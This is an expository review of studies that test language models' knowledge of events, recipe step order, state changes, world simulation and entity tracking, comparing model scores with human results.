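Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". A single score is hard to interpret, because a sentence with rare words scores low even when it describes an ordinary event. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ as little as possible except in plausibility. The model gets a pair right if the plausible sentence has the higher score.

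The table works through one pair with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token and leaving out the full stop.

| Plausible | Probability | Logarithm | Implausible | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.3 | The | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| nanny | 0.0001 | −9.2 | boy | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| tutored | 0.0002 | −8.5 | tutored | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| the | 0.3 | −1.2 | the | 0.3 | −1.2 |
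| boy | 0.02 | −3.9 | nanny | 0.0005 | −7.6 |
| Total | | −25.1 | Total | | −26.5 |

The implausible sentence starts with a much higher probability, because "boy" is a much more common word than "nanny". The plausible one overtakes it at the last word and ends up about four times as probable, so the model gets this pair right. But if the final "boy" had a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.02, the plausible sentence's total log probability would be −26.7 and the model would get the pair wrong. Using the same words in both sentences therefore doesn't fully cancel the effect of word frequency.

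### Five models and 1,215 pairs

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues ran this test on 1,215 sentence pairs in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022). The 2023 version of the study covers five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-weight MPT (2023). These models are now outdated, but all five learned only by predicting words, with no further training to follow instructions, so they are a fair test of what a model can learn from prediction alone. BERT and RoBERTa predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the hidden words.

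In the main set, each implausible sentence is the plausible one with its two nouns swapped. The result is mostly impossible when one noun is a person and the other a thing ("The laptop bought the teacher"), and usually just unlikely when both are people or animals ("The boy tutored the nanny"). In a second set, the last noun changes instead, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A third set, with only 38 pairs, swaps two people whose roles are very clear, such as a cop and a criminal.

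For comparison, people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, for plausibility in the first and third sets and for how common the event is in the second. They count as right on a pair if they gave the plausible sentence a higher average rating. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and guessing would give 50.

| | Teacher, laptop (impossible) | Actor, award or battle (unlikely) | Cop, criminal (unlikely) | Nanny, boy (unlikely) |
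|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| MPT | 97 | 93 | 89 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 91 | 79 | 78 |
| BERT | 95 | 86 | 89 | 77 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 89 | 82 | 75 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 88 | 84 | 74 |

On impossible events, MPT and RoBERTa were statistically indistinguishable from people. On pairs that contrast a likely event with an unlikely one, like the nanny and the boy, every model did better than chance but clearly worse than people. In a series of seven models that read from left to right, accuracy on these pairs rose steadily with size, while accuracy on impossible events was already high in the smallest model.

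The human scores are a demanding standard because each one in the main set is an average over roughly 23 people, which removes most individual mistakes. The researchers also dropped anyone whose ratings of possible and impossible events in that set differed by less than one point, which nearly guaranteed the 100% in the first column. But that filter can't explain the drop from the first column to the last, which averaged 18 points for the models and 5 for people.

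### Why impossible events are easier

The difference between living things and objects explains only part of the models' better scores on impossible events. The second set always pairs a person with a thing, but its bad versions are unlikely instead of impossible. The models averaged 89% on it, compared with 96% on impossible events and 78% on the nanny and the boy. Unlikely events are therefore harder even when the kinds of noun stay the same. Rare words can't explain this, because the words in the second set are more common than those in the impossible pairs.

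Most of the impossible sentences break a selectional restriction, which is a verb's requirement for a certain kind of subject or object. The subject of "buy", for example, has to be a person, or at least something that can act. A model can learn this from the nouns that occur as the subject of "buy", without knowing why a laptop can't buy anything. An older method that stores which nouns typically fill each role of a verb got 90% of the impossible pairs right but did no better than chance on pairs like the nanny and the boy. The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that models know which kinds of things can do what, but much weaker evidence that they can recognize impossible events in general. Kauf and colleagues suggest testing sentences such as "The man was killed twice", where the noun suits the verb but the event can't happen.

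Another problem with unlikely events is that people write about what is worth mentioning. A newspaper will report that a man bit a dog, but not that a dog bit a man. Relative to how often they happen, unlikely events therefore appear too often in text and routine ones too rarely, while impossible events hardly appear at all. This reporting bias would produce the pattern in the table, but the study did not test whether it was the cause.

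Some of the errors are also reasonable. The main set has 19 pairs that at most two of the five models got right, and on four of those, people's average ratings also disagreed with the official answer. For example, it is debatable whether an orderly assisting a dentist is more plausible than the reverse. Other errors show gaps in the models' knowledge. Only one of the five models preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to the reverse, though people had no trouble with that pair.

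### Passives, synonyms and activations

A model that has learned about events should give similar scores to different descriptions of the same event. Kauf and colleagues compared scores for active and passive versions of sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher". The correlation between the two versions was 0.79 to 0.93 for the models and 0.96 for people. When they replaced the words with near-synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer"), the correlation was 0.90 for people but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the models.

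These correlations partly measure vocabulary. A passive sentence has the same nouns and verb as the active one, so scores based only on word frequency would also match well. "Purchased" is rarer than "bought", so the scores for synonyms would differ even if the model treated both events as equally plausible. The models chose the plausible sentence about as often in passive pairs as in active ones, which is better evidence about passives. They must therefore be sensitive to who did what to whom, not just to which noun comes first.

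Vocabulary affects the scores much more than plausibility does. When the nouns in a sentence were swapped, the correlation between the scores of the two versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 across the models, while for human ratings it was slightly negative. In a regression on a scale from 0 to 1, turning a likely event between two people into an unlikely one lowered human ratings by 0.38 and the models' scores by an average of 0.07. Many implausible sentences therefore have higher scores than plausible sentences about something else. A text predictor should favor common words, since writers use them more often, but this makes raw probability a poor measure of plausibility outside a well-matched pair.

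The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' activations to distinguish plausible from implausible sentences. For impossible events, the probes reached the limit set by the human ratings, at least in the late layers. For unlikely events, they beat chance but generally fell short of that limit. A probe trained on impossible events did worse on unlikely ones, which suggests that the models represent broken selectional restrictions partly differently from unlikely events. Probes trained only on active sentences also did much worse on passive ones, though a probe trained on both worked well for both. Plausibility becomes readable in the middle layers, early enough to affect the output, but nobody tested whether changing this information would change the model's preferences.

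### Base models, instruction-tuned models and direct questions

Most people now use models trained further to follow instructions, which can be asked directly which of two sentences is more plausible. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared asking the model with measuring each sentence's probability, on many of the same sentences. They tested three 7-billion-weight models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability.

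| Model | Impossible, base | Impossible, tuned | Nanny and boy, base | Nanny and boy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95 | 93 | 82 | 73 |
| Falcon | 97 | 94 | 79 | 74 |
| MPT | 93 | 93 | 71 | 71 |

The gap between impossible and unlikely events remains. Mistral's base version almost matched the older, larger MPT, which has 30 billion weights, so size isn't the only thing that helps. Tuning did not help on either kind of pair and made Mistral significantly worse on the harder ones. Much of the loss came from active sentences, which suggests that tuning changed how the models respond to wording more than what they know about the events.

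Direct questions gave erratic results. Falcon and MPT answered at chance level with all four prompts, although their probabilities ranked most of the pairs correctly. Tuned Mistral got 84% of the nanny pairs right when the prompt showed both sentences and asked it to choose between "1" and "2", which was better than the result from its probabilities. It was at chance when the prompt introduced the task differently and showed one sentence at a time. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model of this size lacks the knowledge.

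A second experiment tested whether context can make a strange event sensible. "The girl had a little beak" is odd, but it makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." In 90% to 99% of cases, the six models gave the odd word a higher probability after an explanation like this than after a sentence that didn't explain it, such as one saying only that a child was cute. But the full test sentence continues "and a bright yellow tail", and when the researchers scored all of it, the figure fell to between 76% and 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, the models no longer give the tail a low probability, even if nothing has explained the beak, so the score for the whole sentence can hide the effect of context on "beak".

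### Elements of World Knowledge

The sentences about the nanny and the boy test whether a model knows who usually does what, but not whether it knows the concepts from which people build a picture of a situation, such as helping, deceiving, or being to the left of something. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025) designed a test of those concepts in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*. They worried that a model might succeed just by knowing which words occur together. Andreas, who sorted world models into maps and orreries, is a co-author, as is Tenenbaum.

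*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), the first version of the study, describes the basic task as matching a target text with a plausible or an implausible context. Contexts and targets come in pairs. In an invented example:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Context 1 | The lamp is to the left of the book. |
| Context 2 | The lamp is to the right of the book. |
| Target 1 | The book is to the right of the lamp. |
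| Target 2 | The book is to the left of the lamp. |

If a model understands left and right, it should find the first target more probable after the first context, and the second target more probable after the second context:

$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

Each comparison uses the same target twice, so the rarity of the target's words doesn't affect the result. This removes the main weakness of the swapped nouns. Simply matching words doesn't help either, because a model that gave "left" a higher probability after an earlier "left" would get both comparisons wrong.

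Each item has slots for objects, people and places that a program can fill in many ways, so researchers can generate new versions of the test and check whether a model's success depends on particular nouns. The published dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains of knowledge, from social interactions to spatial relations. Ivanova and colleagues ran it on 20 open-weights models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights and compared them with people.

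All 20 models did worse than people, and their scores varied greatly between domains. They were best at social interactions and social properties and worst at physical relations and spatial relations. Text is full of descriptions of people helping and deceiving one another and of how others felt about it, so the words around "deceive" differ a great deal from those around "help". But "left" and "right" occur in nearly the same sentences, even though they describe different arrangements. The probe on text adventures also did worst on directions.

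### Wording or missing knowledge?

On the nanny pairs, tuned Mistral scored 73% by probability and 84% with the best question, while people scored 95%. Changing only the way of asking closed half of the gap. This is only a rough estimate of how many errors come from wording, because it uses the most successful of four prompts on one model, and other prompts made the result worse. Still, a sizeable part of the apparent ignorance in these tests is knowledge that one scoring method misses.

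The remaining errors, such as the one about the craftsman and the trainee, are harder to explain away because they involve ordinary words and the answer is clear to people. Accuracy on unlikely events also improves with model size, as it would if larger models had learned more about who usually does what, though they may also handle awkward phrasing better.

In EWoK, word frequency cannot be the main explanation, since the target stays the same, but other effects of wording are possible. As the beak example showed, adding up probabilities over a long sentence can hide a preference that is clear at the decisive word, though this is less likely with a short target. Domains also differ in vocabulary and sentence structure, so a low score for spatial relations could reflect difficult sentences as well as a poor grasp of space. The most natural check is to change the nouns and phrasing while keeping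 the relation the same. If a model fails on left and right with lamps and books, and again with cups and plates, the better explanation is that it lacks the knowledge or cannot use it.

These results do not show what the largest current models can do. Those models probably handle the example of the nanny and the boy better than a 7-billion-weight model from 2023 does. But testing them the same way is becoming difficult, because developers increasingly restrict access to the models' probabilities. Researchers then have to rely on direct questions, which made Falcon and MPT appear to have no knowledge of events.

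## Recipes and routines: what must come first and what follows

Adding sprinkles to a cake is plausible, but not if the cook has no sprinkles or the cake is still batter. So a model that correctly ranks single events by plausibility may still have a poor grasp of a recipe. Researchers have tested whether language models know how a routine usually goes, which steps depend on one another, and what each step changes.

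### Scripts, preconditions and effects

A script is a person's knowledge of the usual order of events in an everyday activity, such as baking a cake or taking a bath. People use scripts to fill in what a story leaves out. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1979 experiment in which people who read a story about a routine also recalled steps it never mentioned.

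The usual order isn't always a necessary one. A precondition is something that has to be true before a person can carry out a step, and an effect is something that the step changes. In a simple cake recipe, they fit together like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Heat the oven | The oven works | The oven is hot |
| 2. Mix the ingredients | The ingredients are at hand | There is batter |
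| 3. Bake the batter | The oven is hot, and there is batter | There is a hot cake |
| 4. Let the cake cool | There is a hot cake | The cake is cool |
| 5. Make the frosting | Butter and sugar are at hand | There is frosting |
| 6. Frost the cake | The cake is cool, and there is frosting | The cake is frosted |
| 7. Add star-shaped sprinkles | The cake is frosted, and sprinkles are at hand | The cake has sprinkles on it |

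Step 3 has to follow steps 1 and 2 because it needs their effects. Step 7 also depends on step 2, but only through the steps in between. The frosting comes fifth in the list, but a cook could just as well make it while the cake is in the oven. Of the 21 pairs of steps, 16 have a necessary order.

### The missing sprinkles

Hong and colleagues wrote 21 stories about everyday routines, each in three versions. In one version of the cake story, Anne gets out her cake decorations, bakes and frosts a cake, and adds star-shaped sprinkles. In another, she realises early that she has no decorations but adds the sprinkles anyway. The third doesn't mention decorations until the sprinkles appear. About 70 words separate the early mention of decorations from the sprinkles.

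The researchers had 251 native English speakers read three stories each, one short passage at a time, and timed them on the passage with the sprinkles. People took roughly a fifth longer to read it when the story said Anne had no decorations than when it said she had got them out. When the story didn't mention decorations beforehand, they read the passage about as quickly as when she had got them out. Apparently they assumed that someone baking a cake for a party would have something to put on it.

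A language model has no reading times, so the comparison uses surprisal, the negative log of the probability the model gives a word. Less probable words have higher surprisal. GPT-3's figures for the cake story come from an earlier version of the study (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2023). The last column is the average surprisal of the phrase "added star-shaped sprinkles".

| What the story says earlier | Probability of "added" | Surprisal of the phrase |
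|---|---|---|
| Anne gets out the cake decorations | 0.09 | 20.31 |
| Nothing about decorations | 0.02 | 27.94 |
| Anne has no cake decorations | 0.01 | 27.98 |

The sprinkles were almost equally surprising to GPT-3 whether the story hadn't mentioned decorations or had ruled them out, but people treated these two versions very differently.

Hong and colleagues tested 20 models that read from left to right, up to GPT-3.5. Eight of the ten largest, and none of the ten smallest, gave the later event significantly higher surprisal when it contradicted the story. The researchers didn't correct for testing so many models, and they say that with a correction, only the newest version of GPT-3.5 would show a clearly reliable effect. But 21 stories is a small sample. On a larger collection of contradictory stories, all ten of the largest models showed the effect, as did three of the smaller ones.

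All eight models that had registered the contradictions in both collections had trouble with the omitted step. None gave the event significantly lower surprisal when the story left out the earlier step than when it ruled that step out. One version of GPT-3 gave the event significantly higher surprisal when the step was left out.

Every model also had higher surprisal when the story left the step out than when it stated it, and Hong and colleagues count this as a failure to use script knowledge. That seems too harsh, because Anne is more likely to use the decorations if she has just got them out, and a good text predictor should account for that. Reading times show how easily people accept an event, not whether they would have guessed it. The comparison with the contradictory version is better evidence, since Anne might have sprinkles in one story and can't in the other. But the contradictory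 version contains the words "cake decorations", which may make "sprinkles" more probable regardless of the sentence's meaning.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct whether decorations were available to Anne, and similar questions about the other stories. It answered more than 90% correctly, even just before the critical event. OpenAI had by then withdrawn some of the models from the main experiment, so the follow-up used a different model. Still, the result suggests that a model can have the right information about a situation without giving it much weight when predicting the next word.

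### Which steps have to come first

In *CAT-BENCH*, Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked models 2,840 yes-or-no questions about the order of steps in 57 real recipes. For the cake recipe, the questions would include "Must step 3 happen before step 6?" and "Must step 6 happen after step 3?" The answer for steps 4 and 5 would be "no", because the cook can make the frosting before, while or after the cake cools. A model that always answers "yes" would score 76% on the cake recipe but 50% on the benchmark, because half of the benchmark's questions have the answer "no".

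The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The first figure in each pair is for a prompt that asked only for the answer, and the second is for one that also asked the model to explain its answer afterwards.

| Model | Order is necessary | Order is not necessary | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 / 86 | 19 / 57 | 55 / 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 / 93 | 37 / 54 | 57 / 74 |
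| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 / 97 | 46 / 44 | 61 / 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 / 71 | 69 / 45 | 60 / 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 / 82 | 23 / 26 | 54 / 54 |

Most of the models predicted far too often that one step must come before another. Lal and colleagues suspect that the models treat the order of steps in the text as a sign that the order is necessary. For example, if a recipe lists frosting after cooling, they would predict that it must happen in that order.

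Another of their tests complicates this explanation. They swapped two independent steps in the text and asked the same question again, with the same step numbers. A model that relied only on position would answer "yes" both times. GPT-4o, answering without an explanation, changed its answer for 52% of the questions. Since it had judged only 19% of the independent pairs correctly before the swap, at least a third of its answers must have changed from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no". So it was responding to the content of the steps as well as their position. It may have mistaken the usual order for a necessary one, which would make the error a misuse of script knowledge rather than a lack of it.

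The wording of the question also changed the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave matching answers to equivalent "before" and "after" versions of a question only 45% of the time. When it also had to explain its answers, the figure rose to 77%. Without explanations, GPT-4o was more consistent, at 80%, but it answered "yes" to nearly every question, which makes matching answers very likely.

GPT-4o improved more when it answered first and explained afterwards than when it reasoned first. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have helped to produce it, and the improvement must come from the prompt. In published examples, the question became "Explain why or why not", which may have signalled that "no" was a possible answer. That would fit the biggest change in the table, GPT-4o's rise from 19% to 57% on independent steps. Five worked examples from similar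 questions helped almost as much as asking for an explanation. Much of the low score for bare answers therefore reflects how the model approached the question rather than a lack of knowledge about cooking.

Models still made some errors when they gave explanations. Lal and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-4o and attributed 40% to missed connections through an intermediate step, such as the connection between mixing the batter and adding the sprinkles, and 38% to overlooked effects or preconditions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, where about three quarters of GPT-4o's errors are dependencies that don't exist, so the sample may not be typical. People rated the best models' explanations about 3.8 out of 5 on average, although some explanations contradicted the model's own answer.

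The last model they tested was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in writing before answering. It scored 0.80 on their main measure, F1, compared with 0.73 for the next best model, and it was the most consistent, at 85%. It still leaned slightly towards answering "must". All of these models are now old, and later tests have mostly moved to pictures or to more abstract problems. *ISO-Bench* (2025) shows a model a picture of one step and a written description of others, and most models did slightly better on questions about a step's effects than about its preconditions. The annotators' instructions for *MATEO* (2026), another recipe test with pictures, warn that the step numbers may not match the dependencies, evidently because the researchers thought people might make the same mistake.

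*TempoBench* (2025) separates two skills that a recipe question combines, predicting what a system will do next and identifying which earlier inputs were needed for a result. Models that learned to identify the necessary inputs also got better at prediction, but training on prediction didn't help them identify the necessary inputs. If the same is true of recipes, a model could be good at continuing one without being able to identify which steps the cook can skip or rearrange.

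### What an action changes

In *EVENTS REALM*, Spiliopoulou, Pagnoni and colleagues (2022) tested knowledge of effects by asking which attributes of an object an action changes. Baking, for example, changes the batter's temperature and texture but not its owner. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the changes a model names that are real) with recall (the share of the real changes that it names):

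$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If baking changed five of the listed attributes and a model predicted four changes, three of them correctly, its precision would be 0.75, its recall 0.6 and its F1 about 0.67.

PiGLET, one of the two datasets, describes simple actions in a simulated house. After training on about 5,000 examples, RoBERTa and T5 scored 93.9 and 94.1 out of 100, about the same as a model that had learned by acting in the house (94.4). This shows that physical experience isn't necessary for this test, but the test is easy, because a simple method that used only the words and short phrases in each description scored 87.9.

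The other dataset, OpenPI, uses real instructions from wikiHow and is much harder. The researchers trained models on 51 attributes, then tested them on those 51 and 41 new ones. They also varied how they asked, as the table shows. GPT-3 received ten examples in the prompt instead of being trained.

| Model and format | Familiar attributes, F1 | New attributes, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, attributes not named | 49.6 | not possible |
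| RoBERTa, one attribute at a time | 46.6 | 23.5 |
| T5, one attribute at a time | 42.0 | 18.2 |
| T5, all attributes at once | 51.4 | 2.2 |
| T5, random groups of attributes | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3, all attributes at once | 29.7 | 17.7 |

T5's two best scores on familiar attributes are identical, but on new attributes the model trained with random groups scored almost nine times as high. When the prompt always listed the same 51 attributes, T5 learned to ignore the list and name attributes from its training data, whatever the question. A researcher who tried only that format might conclude that the model knew nothing about the new attributes. But the format was also part of the training, so it affected both what the model learned and how well it could express it.

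The low scores on new attributes are also partly due to missing annotations in the dataset. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked T5's errors by hand and found that 41.5% were correct changes that the annotators had left out. But in nearly half of the errors, the model named no change at all. In a separate analysis, RoBERTa did particularly badly on quantities and time, and did better on new attributes that resembled a familiar one than on other new attributes.

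Training models specifically on preconditions and effects can give better results. For *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024), Xie, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 2,000 plans for cooking and similar tasks, with the preconditions and effects of every step, and trained two small models on them. People accepted 77% of the preconditions and 70% of the effects that these models predicted. When GPT-4 used the predicted effects to update a description of the whole kitchen, people accepted 63% of the updates. Each figure comes from only 30 samples. Xie and colleagues also observed that GPT-4 could produce a good deal of correct information about preconditions and effects but didn't necessarily use it when writing a plan, so they had to prompt for it separately.

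In *Structured Event Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang (2024) asked models to judge how the likelihood of an event changes during a procedure. The models did better when they first predicted what had happened to the objects involved, much as written notes help them track objects moved between boxes.

### Language models as simulators

A full world model of baking would give the state of the whole kitchen after any action. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could do this for 31 text games about everyday tasks and elementary science. GPT-4 received the player's action, a structured list of every object and its properties, and usually the rules of the game. It had to write out the next state or list what had changed. An answer was right only if every property was right, and a state contained about ten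 objects on average.

The researchers distinguished the direct result of an action from what the environment then does by itself. If a player turns the oven on, the direct result is that the oven is on. The oven then heats up and the batter inside turns into cake without further action from the player. The table gives GPT-4's best accuracy, in per cent, across six versions of the prompt.

| | Direct result | Environment's part | Both in one step |
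|---|---|---|---|
| Something changes | 77.1 | 49.7 | 59.9 |
| Nothing changes | 90.2 | 93.8 | 73.9 |

These figures come from more than one prompt. With the prompt that produced the 59.9%, GPT-4 was right in only 63.5% of the cases where nothing changed. In the rest, it altered something it should have left alone or made some other mistake. It handled simple on-or-off properties well. Most of its errors involved arithmetic, common sense or science, and temperature was a typical example. When it had to predict both parts in one step, it often focused on the action and left out the consequences.

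Without the game's rules, GPT-4 got less than a quarter of the environment's changes right. It may have known more about ovens and sinks than this score suggests, because a game can set its own rate for heating water, and nobody could guess the exact number.

People scored 80% on a small sample where GPT-4 scored 49%, but that comparison exaggerates the gap. The sample came from the five games where GPT-4 had done worst, the researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4 would get about half right, and the four people had co-written the study. Wang and colleagues also calculate that at 59.9% accuracy per step, GPT-4 would have less than a 1% chance of simulating ten steps perfectly. That is right if every step changes something and one wrong property ruins the simulation, but a slightly wrong oven temperature might not affect how a cake turns out.

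*RLVR-World* (2025) tried to train the missing ability by reinforcement learning on the same games, with a reward for each correct prediction. Most of the improvement over ordinary training on examples came when nothing changed: 34.7 points, compared with 8.9 when something did. The model matched GPT-4 on the unchanged states (both about 74%) but did much worse on the changed ones (33.1% against 51.6%).

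Results on other games are better. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 56.8% of next states correctly in SciWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, and 73.1% after seeing three examples. Open models trained directly on records of play reached 98% there and 99% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. So language models can learn the rules of a restricted world almost perfectly when trained on it. On WebShop, an imitation shopping site where a page can contain almost anything, the accuracy of models given a few examples levelled off in the mid-50s.

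The hardest recent test is *GlobeBench*, by Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) at Patronus AI. It has 1,632 tasks in five domains, and a model has to predict the response to an action from the full history of what an agent has done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first among 20 models with 49.6%, and all 20 failed the same 631 tasks. When a change had to spread to other objects that depended on the changed one, the 20 models averaged only 5.1%, though the best may do considerably better. GPT-4 had the same weakness with the environment's part of each step. It is easier to record that an oven has been turned on than to work out everything that follows from it.

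A simulator's usefulness also depends on which mistakes it makes. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a predicted state can match the real one almost word for word and still lead an agent to make a different decision. If a simulator describes a kitchen correctly except that it lists a hot cake as cool, an agent would frost the cake too early. Length is also a problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review of text-based world models, reports that in experiments on agents that use computers, models could identify the next state fairly reliably but did much worse at matching a whole procedure.

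### World models written as code

A language model can also write the rules once and let an ordinary program run them. The program applies the same rules at every step, so it can't lose track halfway through of whether the oven is on, but it also repeats any mistake in the rules.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Each formal model had to list the players, the possible states, the actions, the probability of each result and what each player can see. Each language model did this three times per game, and 134 of the 135 formal models passed an automatic check that they ran and were internally consistent. Only 28 of those 134 had the same structure as the researchers' reference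 model for the game, compared up to three moves from the start. The mean F1 for structure was 0.37.

| Model | Exact matches out of 27 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

Most of the differences came from adding things rather than leaving them out. In one bidding game, the reference allows two bids and the description ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bids and 101 states. This is a real error because it gives players strategies that don't exist in the original.

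Many of the other mismatches may not be errors. One program for the cake recipe could treat the oven as either cold or hot, and another could add a warming stage in between. Both would be reasonable, but Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises such differences in detail. Scores ranged from 0.10 on the hardest game to 0.63 on the easiest, and varied more between games than between models. When all five models depart from the reference on the same game, the description probably allows several readings. The researchers also switched off the models' written reasoning, so the ranking may be a poor guide to how these models perform in normal use.

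For more open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, only 104 of 135 formal models passed the automatic check. Four of the five language models mostly left out things the researchers expected, while Claude Opus 5 again tended to add extra ones. The same language model could also give different results from the same prompt. In the simple games, only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three attempts. Some of this variation may come from choosing between equally good descriptions, but it makes a single formal model a poor guide to what a language model knows about a situation.

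## Short stories: language models and human readers compared

Most people would need pen and paper to follow twelve operations on seven boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore gave people and language models short stories that a reader can follow without notes (*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*). The largest models were much better than people at identifying where an object ended up. But when other researchers used stories that contradict themselves, many models failed to report the contradiction, even when it could be detected from their activations.

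### Tidying a room

In each story, someone tidies a room and moves objects between a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. A program writes the stories by filling templates with random names, objects and places, at five levels of complexity:

| Level | What the reader has to follow |
|---|---|
| 1 | One object, put in one place |
| 2 | One object, moved from one place to another |
| 3 | Two objects and three places |
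| 4 | Three objects and three places, with the movements interleaved |
| 5 | Four objects and four places |

In a level 4 story, for example, Nora puts a pen in the box, notices a letter in the bag, moves the letter to the drawer, finds a coin there and puts the coin in the box. The reader then has to say where one of these objects is. This is easier to get right than the boxes task, which asks for everything in a box.

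For explicit questions, people typed the place and models generated it. For implicit questions, people chose between two answers. Instead of asking the models directly, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, such as Nora later taking the letter from the drawer or from the bag.

The 48 participants, all native English speakers, read stories from levels 1 to 4. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 people for the explicit questions and 43 for the implicit ones. From level 1 to level 4, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on explicit questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones.

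Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the decline to the number of objects and relations rather than the length of the story. At a given level, people did not do significantly better on objects that appeared later, so they weren't simply forgetting the beginning. But the more complex stories were also longer, and this check doesn't fully separate the effect of complexity from the effect of length.

### Models from 70 million to 72 billion weights

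Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level. Among smaller models, Pythia's accuracy on implicit questions rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights, hardly better than guessing, to 89.6% with 12 billion. It reached the human average of 79.3% with 410 million weights, but people had an easier mix of stories because only the models answered questions at level 5.

Such small models match people only on implicit questions. On explicit ones, people averaged 75.3%. The instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 scored 55.3% with 1 billion weights and 65.6% with 13 billion, and only the 32-billion version, at 93.5%, clearly beat people. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's explicit scores by up to 52.4 points but didn't improve its implicit ones, and the smallest version's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning apparently helped the models state locations that their probabilities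 already reflected.

A model might also answer from general knowledge that a letter is more likely to be in a drawer than in a basket. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the objects with made-up words ("gallel" instead of "wallet") or with improbable things, such as a volcano or happiness. The models gave these stories probabilities at least 100 million times lower, but their accuracy stayed within 3 points of their accuracy on the original stories. They were evidently relying on the text's descriptions of each object.

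### What the time limit and the templates leave out

The templates make the task easier than ordinary reading in one way. In all the published examples, the text states where the object finally goes, so a reader can ignore earlier locations and only has to find the last movement that involves it. StateBench, the set of tracking problems with up to 64,000 changes, calls this kind of change replacement, and models handle it much better than swaps. No story has Nora carry the bag into the kitchen with the letter still inside, so the reader never has to infer that the letter moved too. Made-up words don't make the task harder in this respect, because the sentences keep the same structure.

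A model could also get some implicit questions right through a simpler shortcut, by favouring words that have already appeared in the story. In one example at level 1, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer that the story never mentioned. This shortcut can't explain the results at level 5, where the story mentions all four places and the largest models were still nearly perfect.

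The time limit probably hurt people less than having to rely on memory. A level 4 story has about 50 words, which most adults can read in about 15 seconds. But the question appeared after the story, so people apparently had to answer from memory, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it responds. If people could keep the text in view, they would probably make very few mistakes.

People got about one in eight explicit questions wrong even at level 1, where the only object goes into the only place mentioned, so some of their errors can't come from difficulty with tracking. Lapses of attention are the most likely cause. The researchers also point out that people often settle for a "good-enough" understanding of a text. *Attention Flows* (2026), a study of story summaries, cites evidence that readers of longer narratives tend to summarise them rather than remember precise details.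 A reader has little reason to remember where Nora put a coin unless the story makes it important.

The models' advantage is therefore mainly in retrieving details from a text that people have read once. Drożdż and Heilbron don't claim that models understand stories as well as people do, and cite tests of plot holes as evidence that a gap remains.

### The vegetarian who ordered a cheeseburger

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested whether models recognise a story that doesn't make sense. In one story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and later orders a cheeseburger. In the coherent version, she never worries about her diet, and the rest is the same. Of the 25 story pairs, 18 come from psychology experiments. Albrecht and O'Brien, who devised many of these stories in 1993, found that readers notice such contradictions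 immediately.

The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the sentence about the cheeseburger. They also trained linear probes to tell coherent stories from incoherent ones, using the activations at the end of that sentence or at the end of the story. They then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt.

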